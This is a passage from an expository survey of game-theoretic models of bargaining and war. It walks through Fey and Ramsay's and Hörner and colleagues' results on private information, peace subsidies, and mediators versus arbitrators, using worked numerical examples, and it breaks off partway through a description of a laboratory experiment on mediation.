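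In theory, peace is then easy to arrange. Someone proposes giving side 1 a share p, equal to its chance of winning, and side 2 the remaining 1 − p. If side 1 would win 80% of the time, the proposal is 80–20. War would give side 1 the same 0.8 on average, minus its cost of fighting, so it accepts the proposal however small that cost is. Side 2 accepts 0.2 for the same reason. The proposer needs to know the odds of winning but not either side's cost.

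If a side's cost might be zero, this is also the only division that always works, because two sides with no costs would demand 0.8 and 0.2, which add up to the whole prize. If both costs are certain to be at least 0.05, the division can move by up to 0.05 in either direction.

This result let Fey and Ramsay settle a question about a model they had not solved. In 2008 Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar studied alternating offers in which either side could go to war at any point. They guessed that if each side's costs were secret, there would be a peaceful equilibrium that divided the prize p to 1 − p, perhaps after some delay. If costs can be close to zero, any peaceful equilibrium must divide the prize this way, but there can be no delay, because delay would use up some of the value and the two shares would no longer add up to the whole prize.

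Fearon had written that, under very broad conditions, a side with low enough costs makes an "optimal grab" that carries some chance of war. In an April 2009 draft of the 2011 article, Fey and Ramsay read this as a general claim that private information is enough to create a risk of war when costs are small. That claim is false if the secret is a cost. Fearon's result about the ultimatum still stands, because only a side with the power to name its demand can make a grab. In the 1995 example, A gained by demanding 0.65 of the prize, although every type of B would have accepted an even split. The war came from A's ignorance and its power to make the only offer. A different procedure would have prevented it, but A would have had no reason to agree to one.

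Fey and Ramsay also prove a converse, which is perhaps more useful. If types that would suffer less from war expect to do better in the negotiation, there must be some risk of war.

The reason is that a side's cost of fighting affects its payoff only when it fights. If that cost rises by 0.01 and the side behaves as before, it loses 0.003 if it fights 30% of the time and nothing if it never fights. Across types, the expected payoff therefore falls with cost at a rate equal to the chance of war, so if no type ever fights, all types expect the same payoff. In Fearon's ultimatum, a B with a cost below 0.15 is certain to fight, and its payoff falls one for one with cost, from 0.5 at no cost to 0.4 at a cost of 0.1. Every B with a cost of 0.15 or more settles and gets 0.35.

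A reputation for resolve can therefore improve a side's expected outcome only in negotiations that might end in war. Mediators face the same limit, because a procedure that rewards the more determined side must leave some risk of war.

As in Banks's theorem, a side with a lower cost of war runs at least as high a risk of war, and has at least as high an expected payoff, as it would with a higher cost. Banks also found that the tougher type gets at least as good a settlement, but Fey and Ramsay could not extend that result to disputes with secrets on both sides. The part they did extend depends on a dispute ending either in war or in a settlement. Kenkel and Schram (2023), in *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options*, add choices in between, such as sanctions, cyberattacks and support for rebel groups. In their model, a side that privately expects more from war may be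 less likely to fight, or may get a worse settlement.

### When strength is secret

The other kind of secret concerns who would win. Fey and Ramsay illustrate it with the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. After the 1967 war, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself resolutely. But in 1973 they did not know how well the Israeli army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts, and Syria's leaders believed their military buildup had given them a good chance of winning back the Golan Heights.

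In this version of the model, both sides know the costs, and each side privately knows its own strength. Let P₁ and P₂ again be the chances of winning that the two strongest types expect, averaged over their possible opponents. All types of a side must expect the same payoff if war never happens, so the procedure must give side 1 at least P₁ − c₁ and side 2 at least P₂ − c₂. Both amounts have to come out of a prize of 1:

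(P₁ − c₁) + (P₂ − c₂) ≤ 1, or c₁ + c₂ ≥ P₁ + P₂ − 1.

Fey and Ramsay call the right-hand side c̄. In the running example it is 0.65 + 0.65 − 1 = 0.3. If the two costs add up to at least 0.3, a fixed split can guarantee peace. If they add up to less, no procedure with a right of refusal can guarantee it.

This is Bester and Wärneryd's peace condition in a different unit. Their threshold for the surviving share equals 1/(1 + c̄), which is 0.769 when c̄ is 0.3. Rare strength also has the same effect, since c̄ rises from 0.12 when 20% of sides are weak to 0.48 when 80% are.

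When the uncertainty is about costs, the toughest type of each side has a low cost of fighting. Two such types still agree on the odds of winning, so before costs they expect to win p and 1 − p, which add up to 1. A low cost reduces a side's losses from fighting but does not raise its expected winnings.

When strength is uncertain, the strongest type knows that most or all of its possible opponents are weaker and none is stronger, so it expects to win more often than it would against an equal. The strongest type on the other side expects the same. In the running example, their combined claims exceed the prize by 0.3 before costs, so a settlement can prevent war only if the two sides' costs of fighting total at least 0.3.

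As long as extra strength always improves the odds, stronger types again get higher payoffs if and only if there is a risk of war. Fey and Ramsay apply this to a 1998 model by Alastair Smith, in which a leader announces whether his country will defend an ally. Smith had concluded, after several intermediate steps, that the announcement can convey information only if there is some chance of war. This follows almost at once from the general result. In a peaceful equilibrium all types of leader must do equally well, including in how their own voters treat them. If the announcement revealed anything about competence, voters would remove the less competent leaders, who would then do worse.

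The risk of war is tied less closely to a side's strength than to its cost of fighting. Fey and Ramsay prove that if one type always fights, so do all stronger types of that side, and if one type never fights, neither do any weaker ones. For types in between, the risk need not rise steadily with strength. Extra strength may greatly change the chance of winning against one opponent and barely change it against another, so the incentive constraints restrict which opponents a type fights more than how many.

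### A peaceful split that the proposer would rather not offer

When the costs exceed c̄, some procedure can guarantee peace, but another procedure may still lead to war. Fey and Ramsay show this with William Reed's 2003 model, in which side 1 makes a single offer. Side 2 knows the probability p that side 1 would win, but side 1 knows only that p lies between a and b, with all values equally likely.

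Let a be 0.3 and b be 0.7, and let war cost each side 0.15. Side 1 expects to win half the time, so its war payoff is 0.35. Side 2 is strongest when p is 0.3, which makes its war payoff 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55. The two payoffs add up to 0.9, so any fixed split that gives side 1 between 0.35 and 0.45 prevents war.

Side 1 could demand 0.45, the top of this range, and every type of side 2 would accept. If it demands slightly more, only the few strongest types refuse. Suppose it demands 0.45 + d. Side 2 then fights whenever p is below 0.3 + d, which happens with probability d/0.4. Side 1's expected payoff is 0.45 + 0.25d − 1.25d², which is largest at d = 0.1. So side 1 demands 0.55 and accepts a 25% risk of war. This raises its expected payoff from 0.45 to 0.4625 and lowers side 2's from 0.55 to 0.4625.

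With these odds, c̄ is half the width of the range from a to b, or 0.2. The ultimatum is peaceful only if the total cost reaches the full width, 0.4.

| Total cost of war | Can some procedure guarantee peace? | Chance of war when side 1 makes the only offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No | 75% |
| 0.2 | Yes | 50% |
| 0.3 | Yes | 25% |
| 0.4 | Yes | 0% |

In the two middle rows, the procedure causes the war, and private information is only part of the explanation. In the top row, every procedure carries some risk of war, though other procedures may carry much less than 75%.

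### A bigger prize and a payment for keeping the peace

In this model, the effect of a larger resource on the incentive to fight depends on whether the extra value can be won in a war.

Suppose it can, and suppose the costs of fighting stay fixed. A more valuable prize then makes peace harder to guarantee. In the running example, costs of 0.15 for each side are just enough for peace when the prize is worth 1. If prospectors then find oil and the prize is worth 2, a strong side expects 1.3 − 0.15 = 1.15 from war. Two strong sides would together need 2.3 to settle, but there is only 2 to divide. The two sides' costs must total at least 0.3 times the value of the prize, which is now 0.6.

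This conclusion depends on the costs being fixed. In Bester and Wärneryd's model, war destroys a share of the prize, so doubling the prize doubles the damage and the threshold does not change. Real wars have both fixed and proportional costs. For example, a higher oil price increases the loss from a burnt oil field but not the number of soldiers who die.

Value that exists only in peace has the opposite effect. If war costs each side 0.1, two strong sides each want 0.55, or 1.1 in total. If an outside power pays 0.1 on condition that there is no war, an even split gives each side the 0.55 it needs. In general, Fey and Ramsay find that the smallest subsidy that guarantees peace is c̄ − (c₁ + c₂), which here is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

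The condition attached to the payment matters as much as its size. If the sides received the 0.1 whether or not they fought, it would not affect their choice. If the winner of a war could seize it, the prize would become 1.1 and the costs of war would have to reach 0.33, so the shortfall would grow from 0.1 to 0.13. Trade that a war would cut off meets the condition better than weapons or cash that an army could capture.

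Subsidies are also expensive compared with the destruction they prevent. Without the payment, the procedure with the least war in this example has strong pairs always fight and all other pairs settle. A quarter of disputes then end in war, and each war destroys 0.2, for an average loss of 0.05. The subsidy costs 0.1 in every dispute. Paying it only to pairs that claim to be strong would save nothing, because every type must still expect 0.55, so the average payment must still be 0.1. The outside power therefore spends twice as much as the two sides would have lost on average, and it needs its own reasons to want peace, such as avoiding refugee flows or disrupted trade.

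In some disputes the subsidy would have to be almost as large as the prize. If 99% of sides were weak, a strong side beat a weak one 99% of the time, and the costs of war were negligible, two strong sides would together expect to win 1.97 prizes by fighting. Fey and Ramsay see their result as support for the view, associated with Charles Kindleberger and Robert Gilpin, that a dominant power makes the world more peaceful, as long as it is willing to pay.

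Outsiders usually find it easier to punish than to subsidize. But Fey and Ramsay prove that a mediator who tries to discourage bluffing by taking part of the prize away from sides that claim to be strong doesn't make peace easier to reach. Since all types must expect the same payoff if war never happens, the total that the procedure has to hand out depends on what the strongest type needs to accept peace. Anything the mediator takes away makes that total harder to reach.

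Allowing settlements to be worth less than the whole prize also helps answer the objection that most wars end in negotiation, because a settlement after some fighting divides what is left. Fey and Ramsay report that their main results still hold if the sides can fight for a while and then settle, and only decisive military outcomes count as war.

### Secrets that are related

So far, a side's own type has given it no information about its opponent's. But rivals' prospects are often related, so a side with good reason to expect an easy victory should also expect its opponent to be pessimistic. In principle, this could help a procedure detect lies.

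Suppose war is worth 0.6 to a side that holds an advantage and 0.2 to a side that does not. Three cases are equally likely: side 1 has the advantage, side 2 has it, or neither does. No fixed split works, because the two strongest types would need 1.2 between them. But a procedure can give 0.6 to a side that claims the advantage when the other does not, split the prize evenly if neither claims it, and leave them to fight if both do. A side without the advantage expects 0.45 if it is honest, the average of 0.5 and 0.4. If it lies, it gets 0.6 half the time and a war worth 0.2 the other half, an average of 0.4. So nobody lies, and peace is guaranteed even though the peace condition fails, because the two sides never both have the advantage.

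Compte and Jehiel prove that this solution no longer works when private information is dispersed, each party can veto any deal, and no outsider adds money.

Fey and Ramsay independently found the same result in a special case that shows why it holds. Each side knows its own war payoff, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and both know that the two payoffs add up to less than 1. All such pairs are equally likely. A side with a war payoff of 0.4 therefore knows that its opponent's payoff is between 0 and 0.6.

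The first case has a third party that can hold both sides to its terms. It asks each side for its war payoff and pays each what it claims, as long as the claims add up to less than 1. If they add up to 1 or more, someone must have lied, and the third party fines both by giving each its claim minus 1, the value of the whole prize. If a side with a payoff of 0.4 claims 0.6, the opponent's payoff is below 0.4 two times out of three, so the claims fit and the liar gets 0.6. Otherwise it gets −0.4. The lie is worth 0.267 on average, less than the 0.4 it would get by being honest.

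In effect, each side bets that the opponent's claim will fit with its own, and only an honest side is certain to win. Honest sides never pay a fine, there is never a war, and the third party keeps everything that peace saves, which averages a third of the prize. The third party must be able to impose the fines, but it doesn't need to be impartial, since it could give all of these savings to one side instead of keeping them.

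With a right of refusal, the bet no longer deters lying. A liar whose claim doesn't fit goes to war instead of paying the fine, and war is worth 0.4 to it, the same as it would have got by being honest. Claiming 0.6 now brings 0.6 two times out of three and 0.4 otherwise, or 0.533 on average. The problem arises because liars can refuse too. A rule that protected only honest sides would not have caused it, since the honest side was never worse off than in war under the original scheme.

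Deterring lies then requires promising the two sides more than the whole prize. Fey and Ramsay's inequalities imply that a side with war payoff w must expect at least (1 + w)/2, which is what it would expect if it always received the whole prize minus the opponent's war payoff. A side with a war payoff of 0.4 must therefore expect at least 0.7. Averaged over all types, each side needs at least two thirds of the prize, so together they need at least four thirds. Each side has to be promised the whole gain from peace, just as getting honest answers from Myerson and Satterthwaite's traders required giving them, in total, twice what the trade created.

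Some wars are unavoidable, and Fey and Ramsay concluded in their April 2009 draft that the best procedure settles the disputes in which war would be most destructive and lets the others end in war. The published article leaves this part out, and the draft's exact dividing line is wrong because of an algebra slip. Solved correctly, the draft's equations imply that the procedure should settle a dispute whenever war would destroy at least a quarter of the prize. About 44% of disputes then end in war, but the average loss is only about 5% of the prize.

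The quarter is the same one that Myerson and Satterthwaite found for trade, and the two problems have the same structure. Side 1's war payoff corresponds to the seller's valuation, and the prize minus side 2's war payoff corresponds to the buyer's. The difference between the two valuations corresponds to what war would destroy.

A simple procedure can reach this outcome without an enforcer. Each side writes down a claim without seeing the other's. If the claims fit within the prize, each side gets its claim plus half of what is left over. Otherwise they fight. In one equilibrium, a side that could still reach a settlement claims a quarter of the prize plus two thirds of its war payoff. Sides with war payoffs of 0.4 and 0.2 claim 0.517 and 0.383, leaving 0.1, and settle at 0.567 and 0.433. If the war payoffs are 0.5 and 0.3, the claims of 0.583 and 0.45 add up to more than the prize, and the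 sides fight a war that destroys a fifth of it. Each side claims more than its war payoff because doing so gets it more on average.

### Whether war needs two willing sides

All these results assume that either side can start a war alone. A rival assumption is that both sides must choose to fight. It goes back to Blainey's account of war as a disagreement about relative strength, which political scientists call mutual optimism because both sides must expect to do better by fighting than by settling.

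If war needed both sides' consent, an opponent's willingness to fight would undercut a side's optimism. In the running example, with a cost of 0.1 for each side and an even split as the status quo, a strong side expects 0.55 from war and would like to fight, while a weak side expects 0.25 and would never agree to it. So an opponent that agrees to fight must be strong. War against a strong opponent is worth only 0.4, less than the 0.5 the strong side already has, so once it works this out, it no longer wants war. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, prove a general version. If both sides know that war is wasteful, and war happens only when both prefer it to a settlement and both can see that it is coming, then mutual optimism cannot cause a war between rational sides.

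Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Cause of War*, reply that this proof depends on two implausible assumptions, and that relaxing either allows war when the sides are optimistic enough. The requirement that both sides consent to fight is hard to reconcile with many wars. Japan, for example, did not need American agreement to attack Pearl Harbor. A state under attack can avoid fighting only by giving in, as Denmark and Luxembourg did in 1940, and Fey and Ramsay's later definition of a voluntary agreement allows for that.

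Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, then drop the consent requirement themselves and still reject mutual optimism as an explanation for war. They argue that when either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither always necessary for war nor always sufficient. Two examples above illustrate this. In Fearon's ultimatum, war can break out even though the sides agree about the odds. In the running example with a cost of 0.15 for each side, an even split keeps the peace between two strong sides that each put their chance of winning at 65%.

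## 2015: a mediator who cannot enforce anything

Bester and Wärneryd's procedure for making war as unlikely as possible needs someone who can impose terms on both sides, but most mediators can only suggest them. Hörner and colleagues kept the model and took away the power to impose terms. They found that war would be no more likely, provided that the mediator hears each side in private and sometimes keeps what she has heard to herself.

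Third parties mediated 30% of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and 46% of those between 1990 and 2001. Many mediators practise shuttle diplomacy, travelling back and forth to meet each side alone, as Henry Kissinger famously did in the Middle East in the early 1970s. Realist political scientists doubt that such mediators achieve much without a powerful state behind them. Liberal ones think that a third party can also help by persuading people and managing information.

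### Arbitrator, mediator and facilitator

All three procedures that Hörner and colleagues compare begin with each side reporting whether it is strong or weak, truthfully or not.

An arbitrator hears the reports in private and then imposes a division or lets the sides fight. A side that has agreed to take part cannot withdraw.

A mediator also hears the reports in private, but she can only propose a division, which each side separately accepts or refuses. War follows if either side refuses or if she quits without proposing anything.

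A facilitator passes on everything each side says, so the sides could just as well talk directly. Both announce their strength at the same time, the proposed terms depend on what they announce, and either side can refuse. The World Trade Organization's procedure for settling disputes likewise requires all communications between the parties to be transparent.

An arbitrator can do anything a mediator can, and a mediator can reproduce direct talks by publishing what she hears. The chance of war therefore rises or stays the same from arbitration to mediation, and again from mediation to direct talks.

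### The one offer that needs an enforcer

In the running example at θ = 0.8, an arbitrator gives a strong side 0.597 against a weak one and splits the prize evenly between equals, except that strong pairs fight 57% of the time. Only the strong side's 0.597 needs enforcement. A strong side offered that share can infer that its opponent is weak, and would refuse if it could because it expects 0.64 from war. A weak side prefers its 0.403 to the 0.16 it expects from fighting a strong opponent, and equals prefer half the prize to the 0.4 each expects from war.

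Raising the offer to 0.64 gets the strong side to accept, but it also increases what a weak side gains by claiming to be strong against a weak opponent, from 0.097 to 0.14. To cancel that gain, two strong sides have to fight 82% of the time instead of 57%, and war breaks out in 20.6% of disputes instead of 14.3%.

With a facilitator, this is the best that honest announcements can achieve. Some talks between strong sides must be made to fail, and the two sides can arrange this without outside help by generating a random number together. Each side names a number between 0 and 1 at the same moment, and they add the two and keep only the decimal part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If one side picks at random, the result is random whatever the other picks, so neither can control it.

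### Hiding a weak opponent

A mediator gets back to 14.3% by making some of her proposals ambiguous.

| What the sides report | What the mediator does at θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes an even split |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 64–36 in favour of the strong side 69% of the time, an even split 31% of the time |
| Both strong | Proposes an even split 43% of the time, quits 57% of the time |

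A strong side that gets the 64–36 proposal knows that its opponent is weak and has nothing to gain by fighting. A strong side that gets an even split cannot tell whom it faces. Strong opponents lead to that proposal 43% of the time and weak ones 31% of the time, so the chance that the opponent is weak is 5/12, and war is worth

5/12 × 0.64 + 7/12 × 0.4 = 0.5,

which is exactly what the mediator proposes. So the strong side is just willing to accept. Had it known that its opponent was weak, it would have attacked.

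Averaged over the two proposals, a strong side gets 0.597 against a weak one, the same as it gets from the arbitrator. A weak side that pretends to be strong therefore expects the same as under the arbitrator, and the same 57% rate of war between two strong sides is enough to deter it.

To see why the mediator cannot do better, write q for the chance that a side is strong, p for the chance that a strong side beats a weak one, s for the chance that a mixed pair gets an even split, and w for the chance that the mediator quits when both sides claim strength. The weak must not gain by claiming strength:

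(1 − q)·½ + q·[s·½ + (1 − s)(1 − pθ)] ≥ (1 − q)·[s·½ + (1 − s)·pθ] + q·[(1 − w)·½ + w(1 − p)θ].

The left side is what a weak side expects from honesty and the right side what it expects from bluffing. The strong must also accept each proposal they receive. They accept pθ, here 0.64, because that is their war payoff against a weak opponent. They accept an even split if

½ ≥ [(1 − q)s·pθ + q(1 − w)·θ/2] / [(1 − q)s + q(1 − w)],

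where the right side is the war payoff of a strong side that has just been offered half. With the numbers of the running example, the two conditions shrink to

0.34w ≥ 0.28(1 − s) and 0.14s ≤ 0.1(1 − w).

The mediator wants w as low as possible. The condition on the left lets her quit less often if she gives mixed pairs more even splits, because claiming strength is then worth less. The condition on the right limits how many she can give, because a strong side offered an even split will suspect a weak opponent and fight if too many even splits go to mixed pairs rather than strong pairs. At the lowest possible w both conditions hold with equality, which gives w = 4/7 and s = 15/49, the 57% and 31% in the table.

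No other constraint limits the mediator. Weak sides accept every offer. Under mediation, unlike arbitration, a side can lie and then refuse the terms, but neither type gains from this. A weak side that claims to be strong is offered at least half, so it never prefers war, which is worth at most 0.4 to it. A strong side that poses as weak does best by rejecting every offer and fighting, which is worth 0.52, the same as it gets by being honest.

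The construction works whenever the arbitrator's terms need enforcing, because the share the arbitrator gives a strong side against a weak one then lies between half and pθ, so some mixture of the two proposals averages out to it. Hörner and colleagues prove that this mixture also leaves the strong side indifferent between accepting the even split and fighting. The arbitrator already gave strong sides no more on average than war would, so if one proposal is worth exactly as much as fighting, the other must be as well.

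However, about 15% of all disputes in the example end in an even split that the strong side would reject if it learned its opponent's strength. A leak or a good spy could undo any of these settlements, and nothing in the model keeps that information secret after the sides sign.

### A strong side that poses as weak

When the gain from fighting a weak opponent is small compared with the loss from fighting a strong one, the mediator also has to conceal some information from sides that claim to be weak.

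Suppose only 20% of sides are strong and war destroys a quarter of the prize. Compared with an even split, a strong side gains 0.1 of the prize by fighting a weak opponent and loses 0.125 by fighting a strong one. Under the procedure that minimizes war, two strong sides always fight, while a strong and a weak side fight 23% of the time and otherwise settle 60–40 in the strong side's favor. War breaks out in 11.4% of disputes. The strong side's 60% share equals what it would expect from fighting a weak opponent, so the mediator doesn't need to hide that the opponent is weak.

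But if weak pairs always got an even split, a strong side could gain by posing as weak. If offered half, it would know its opponent was weak, and it would attack and expect 0.6. If offered 0.4, it would know its opponent was strong, and it would accept, because it could expect only 0.375 from fighting. On average it would get 0.559, slightly more than the 0.555 it would get by being honest. In the running example at θ = 0.8, posing as weak doesn't help, because the strong side would be offered only 0.36 against a strong opponent and could expect 0.4 from war.

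To remedy this, the mediator sometimes gives two weak sides a 60–40 split instead of an even one, with equal odds of favoring either side. If she does this in at least 4.8% of cases between weak sides, a side offered 0.4 may be facing a weak opponent worth attacking, and a strong side posing as weak no longer does better than an honest strong side. Weak sides accept the smaller share because war is worth no more than 0.375 to them, and they still get half on average when paired with each other.

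A facilitator has no such remedy. To keep strong sides honest, the open procedure has to raise their share against weak sides from 0.6 to 0.605. This makes bluffing more tempting for weak sides, so mixed pairs have to fight 26% of the time and the chance of war rises to 12.3%. Secrecy lowers the chance of war by less than one percentage point in this case.

### When secrecy helps

Hörner and colleagues state the general conditions with two numbers. One is the odds that a side is strong, λ = q/(1 − q). The other compares what a strong side gains by fighting a weak opponent with what it loses by fighting a strong one, both measured against an even split:

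γ = (pθ − ½) / (½ − θ/2).

An even split keeps the peace without any reports if λ is at least γ, which is the peace condition for two equal sides. If λ is smaller than γ, private reports work better than open talks when γ is below 1 or λ is more than half of γ. Otherwise an arbitrator, a mediator and a facilitator do equally well. In the running example, λ is 1 and γ is 0.14/0.1 = 1.4 at θ = 0.8, and private reports help when θ is between 0.769 and 0.833.

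| θ | Mixed pairs offered an even split | War with a mediator (or an arbitrator) | War with a facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 97% | 0.4% | 16.8% |
| 0.78 | 69% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.80 | 31% | 14.3% | 20.6% |
| 0.82 | 9% | 21.2% | 23.2% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 39.3% | 39.3% |

Secrecy helps most just above the threshold for peace. At θ = 0.77, strong sides need only slightly more than half, so the mediator can propose an even split to nearly everyone and almost never has to quit. If the sides instead tell each other their strength, a strong side insists on 0.616 against a weak one, and the temptation to bluff is nearly as large as at θ = 0.8. At θ = 0.85, an arbitrator would already give strong sides everything they would get from war, so neither enforcement nor secrecy adds anything.

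The last column assumes that each side announces its type honestly. The sides could instead randomise, with a weak side sometimes claiming to be strong. Hörner and colleagues prove that wherever secrecy helps, no randomised announcement makes war as unlikely as the mediator does. They could not rule out that talks of unlimited length would do better, though in their simulations two rounds showed no improvement over one. If the sides reveal nothing, the best outcome at θ = 0.8 is a 64–36 split that a strong side 2 always refuses, and half of all disputes end in war.

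In the running example, weak sides gain from secrecy and strong sides lose a little. At θ = 0.8, a weak side expects 0.451 with a mediator and 0.430 with a facilitator, while a strong side expects 0.520 with a mediator and 0.529 with a facilitator.

### A mediator who walks away

When both sides claim strength, the mediator has to quit 57% of the time, even though she wants peace and knows that both would accept an even split. This is probably the hardest part of the theory to believe. But if she proposed the split instead, weak sides would learn to claim strength, and strong sides could no longer trust an even split.

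Hörner and colleagues therefore assume that the mediator can commit herself in advance. They also work out what happens if she cannot and always seeks peace once she has heard the reports. If the sides were honest, she could find terms that any pair would accept, so there would never be a war. But the sides would be honest only if strong and weak sides expected the same share. For at least one side that share is no more than half, and at θ = 0.8 a strong side wants 0.52. So the sides cannot be honest with her, and she does no better than open talks. An arbitrator without commitment does worse still, because he would impose peace on everyone and strong sides would refuse to take part.

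So the power to leave matters more in this model than the power to enforce. As evidence that real mediators have this power, Hörner and colleagues looked at 134 attempts to settle disputes, of which 91 failed. After about 42% of the failures, the mediator did not try again with the same two sides within ten years. This evidence is weak, and they don't claim much for it. A mediator who stays away may have lost interest or not been invited back, rather than carried out a threat.

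Their case study is Kofi Annan's mediation in Kenya after the disputed presidential election of December 2007. Annan told the two parties that he would not be available forever, and he suspended the talks when they stalled. The parties then negotiated with more urgency. But Annan used the threat of leaving to extract concessions, while the mediator in the model leaves to discourage both sides from exaggerating their strength. She has to leave even when both sides have been reasonable.

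The mediator quits only when both sides have claimed to be strong, so when she leaves, each side learns that the other is strong. They could still agree on an even split by themselves. In the model they go to war because each expects the other to attack, and if one side attacks, the other gains nothing by holding back. It would be just as consistent for both sides to expect peace. But if they foresaw that they would settle anyway, the mediator's quitting would no longer deter bluffing.

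### Shuttle diplomacy when only costs are secret

Five years earlier, Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, found that a mediator whose only information comes from the two sides can achieve no more than they could by talking to each other. In their model both sides know the odds of winning, and only the costs of fighting are secret.

In their example, side 1 makes an ultimatum over a prize worth 1. Side 1 would win a war 40% of the time at a cost of 0.1. Side 2's cost is either 0.1 or 0.5 with equal odds, so its war payoff is either 0.5 or 0.1. If side 1 demands half the prize, side 2 always accepts. If it demands 0.9, only a high-cost side 2 accepts, and side 1 expects ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.6. Since this is more than 0.5, side 1 demands 0.9, and the chance of war is 50%.

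A mediator visits side 2 and asks for its cost. If she will pass on the answer, a high-cost side 2 will claim a low cost, because it would get 0.5 by lying and 0.1 by telling the truth. If she will keep the answer secret, side 2 has no reason to lie, but side 1 learns nothing. Either way, side 1 demands 0.9.

Fey and Ramsay prove this for any bargaining rules that respect voluntary agreement, whatever the mediator wants and however many private or public meetings she holds. In the proof, the two sides replace her. Each announces its cost, and together they draw a random number by adding two numbers and dropping the whole part of the sum. They use it to select one of the recommendations she might have made for those costs, with the same odds she would have used. If a side departs from the recommendation, both reject the outcome and fight, so neither gains by departing.

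The replacement works because learning the opponent's cost does not change a side's own war payoff, so a side that knows everything still accepts any settlement it would have accepted from a mediator. When strength is secret, learning about the opponent does change that payoff. In the running example at θ = 0.8, a strong side that has just been offered an even split values war at 0.5 and accepts. If it then learned that its opponent was weak, it would value war at 0.64 and refuse. Both papers trace the disagreement to this difference, so their results are compatible. Private meetings help when the sides are unsure who would win, but make no difference when the sides doubt only each other's resolve.

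Fey and Ramsay's theorem takes the bargaining rules as given. In the example, a fixed 40–60 split, matching the odds of winning, would prevent every war. But side 1 makes the only offer, and a mediator who only carries messages cannot take that power away.

A mediator who has her own information is in a better position. In 1990, when India and Pakistan seemed close to war, the American envoy Robert Gates shared intelligence and the results of war games with both governments to convince them that neither would gain from a war. But the mediator also has to be believed. In a 2003 model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, a neutral mediator who only wants peace would always report that the opponent was ready to fight, because that report produces a generous offer, so nobody would listen to her. In the model, a mediator with some bias can be believed.

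The evidence fits the theorem, though it fits other explanations too. Fey and Ramsay cite a 2008 study by Burcu Savun, which estimated that mediation has a 40% chance of success when the mediator has a lot of independent information and a 1% chance when she has none. Savun measured information by a mediator's embassies, trade and alliances with the two sides. Those ties also give a mediator influence and a stake in the outcome, so it is hard to separate the effect of what she knows from the effect of what she can offer or threaten. Fey and Ramsay also studied 688 crises between 1937 and 1984 and found that mediators who only passed on information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended, while other kinds of mediation helped. This could mean that the secret was usually resolve, but it could equally mean that the secret was strength and few mediators could commit to walking away.

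### How far the equality reaches

The power to enforce a settlement usually helps. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) compares the same three ways of settling a dispute in a model where an informed adviser and a decision maker want somewhat different things. In that model, an arbitrator can do strictly better than a mediator. Hörner and colleagues call their 2015 result about war surprising for this reason.

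The proof covers only two types and two sides that are equally likely to be strong. The second restriction may not matter much, because a mediator can do as well as an arbitrator in at least one case where the sides are unequal. Suppose war leaves 75% of the prize, and side 1 is strong with probability 50% and side 2 with probability 20%. The strongest types need shares of 0.555 and 0.4875 to settle, which add up to slightly more than the whole prize. An arbitrator can hold the chance of war to 4.9% by letting pairs in which both sides are strong fight 49% of the time. A mediator can match this with the two kinds of concealment already described. She proposes an even split to 16% of the pairs in which only side 1 is strong and to 64% of those in which only side 2 is, and she varies her proposals to weak pairs so that they average 55–45 in favour of side 1.

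The mediator's problem is harder with more than two types. With two, she only has to persuade the strong to accept, and two proposals are enough. If there is also a middling type, she has to keep both the middling and the strong willing to accept, using proposals that add up to the prize for every pair of types, and she has to deter more ways of understating strength. Overstating strength causes no new trouble, since a side that does so will accept anything the stronger type would accept. Hörner and colleagues note that there is no general method for such problems when both sides have secrets and the third party's power is limited. Bester and Wärneryd's least-war procedure was already irregular with four types, so the two-type case is weak support for Hörner and colleagues' claim to have settled the dispute between realists and liberals.

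Enforcement does matter when the two sides' private information is related, as in Fey and Ramsay's earlier case of a third party who could impose fines.

The theory also assumes that the two sides will choose a mediator who minimises war. Kim (2017), in *Interim third-party selection in bargaining*, models two sides that choose a third party after each has learned its own strength. In a class of such disputes, neither side wants to seem weak, so they choose the third party that is best for the strong and worst for the weak, which makes conflict more likely than it needs to be. At θ = 0.8, for example, a weak side would do better with a confidential mediator and a strong one with open talks, so a side that insists on confidentiality reveals that it is weak. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Toward an Understanding of Optimal Mediation Choice*, start from a similar prediction in the first systematic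 laboratory study of how people choose mediators. According to Kim and Lee (2024), in *Biased Mediation*, two sides that are sufficiently uncertain about each other will accept a biased mediator as long as the bias is not too strong.

In Hörner and colleagues' model, the mediator needs only one private meeting with each side, because each already knows its own strength and has one thing to report. In real shuttle diplomacy, the mediator goes back and forth for weeks. Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024), in *Shuttle Diplomacy*, explain the repeated visits by assuming that the parties do not fully know what a settlement is worth to them, and that the mediator helps each find out privately while she adjusts the terms. In their model, repeated visits always make an efficient settlement possible, but a single round of mediation does not.

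## 2017 to 2020: laboratory tests

In theory, a mediator who cannot enforce anything can keep war as rare as an arbitrator can, but only if both sides tell her the truth and accept her proposals without knowing whether the opponent is weak. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) had students play Hörner and colleagues' game to see whether they would do both. The students were more honest with a mediator than with each other, but they fought about as often either way.

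### The game and its results

In the experiment, the prize is 100 and war leaves 70, so θ is 0.7. A strong side always beats a weak one and takes all 70, while sides of equal strength get 35 each. Each side was strong with probability one half in half of the sessions and one third in the others. A strong side expects 52.5 from war when that probability is one half and 58.3 when it is one third. Two strong sides together need more than 100 in both cases, so the peace condition fails.

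Casella and colleagues ran 12 sessions with 12 people each. The participants, mostly undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College, earned $28 on average. After ten practice rounds without communication, each group played three versions of the game, with new strengths and new anonymous opponents in every round.

In direct talks, the two sides told each other that they were strong or weak, or stayed silent. Each then demanded 30, 50 or 70, or walked out, and incompatible demands led to war. In another version, they had the same choice of messages but sent them privately to a computer that followed the optimal programme for a mediator. Everyone could see this programme on a screen throughout. In the last version, a third student acted as mediator and could propose whatever she liked. She earned 60 if both sides accepted her proposal, 20 if either refused it, and 40 if she quit.

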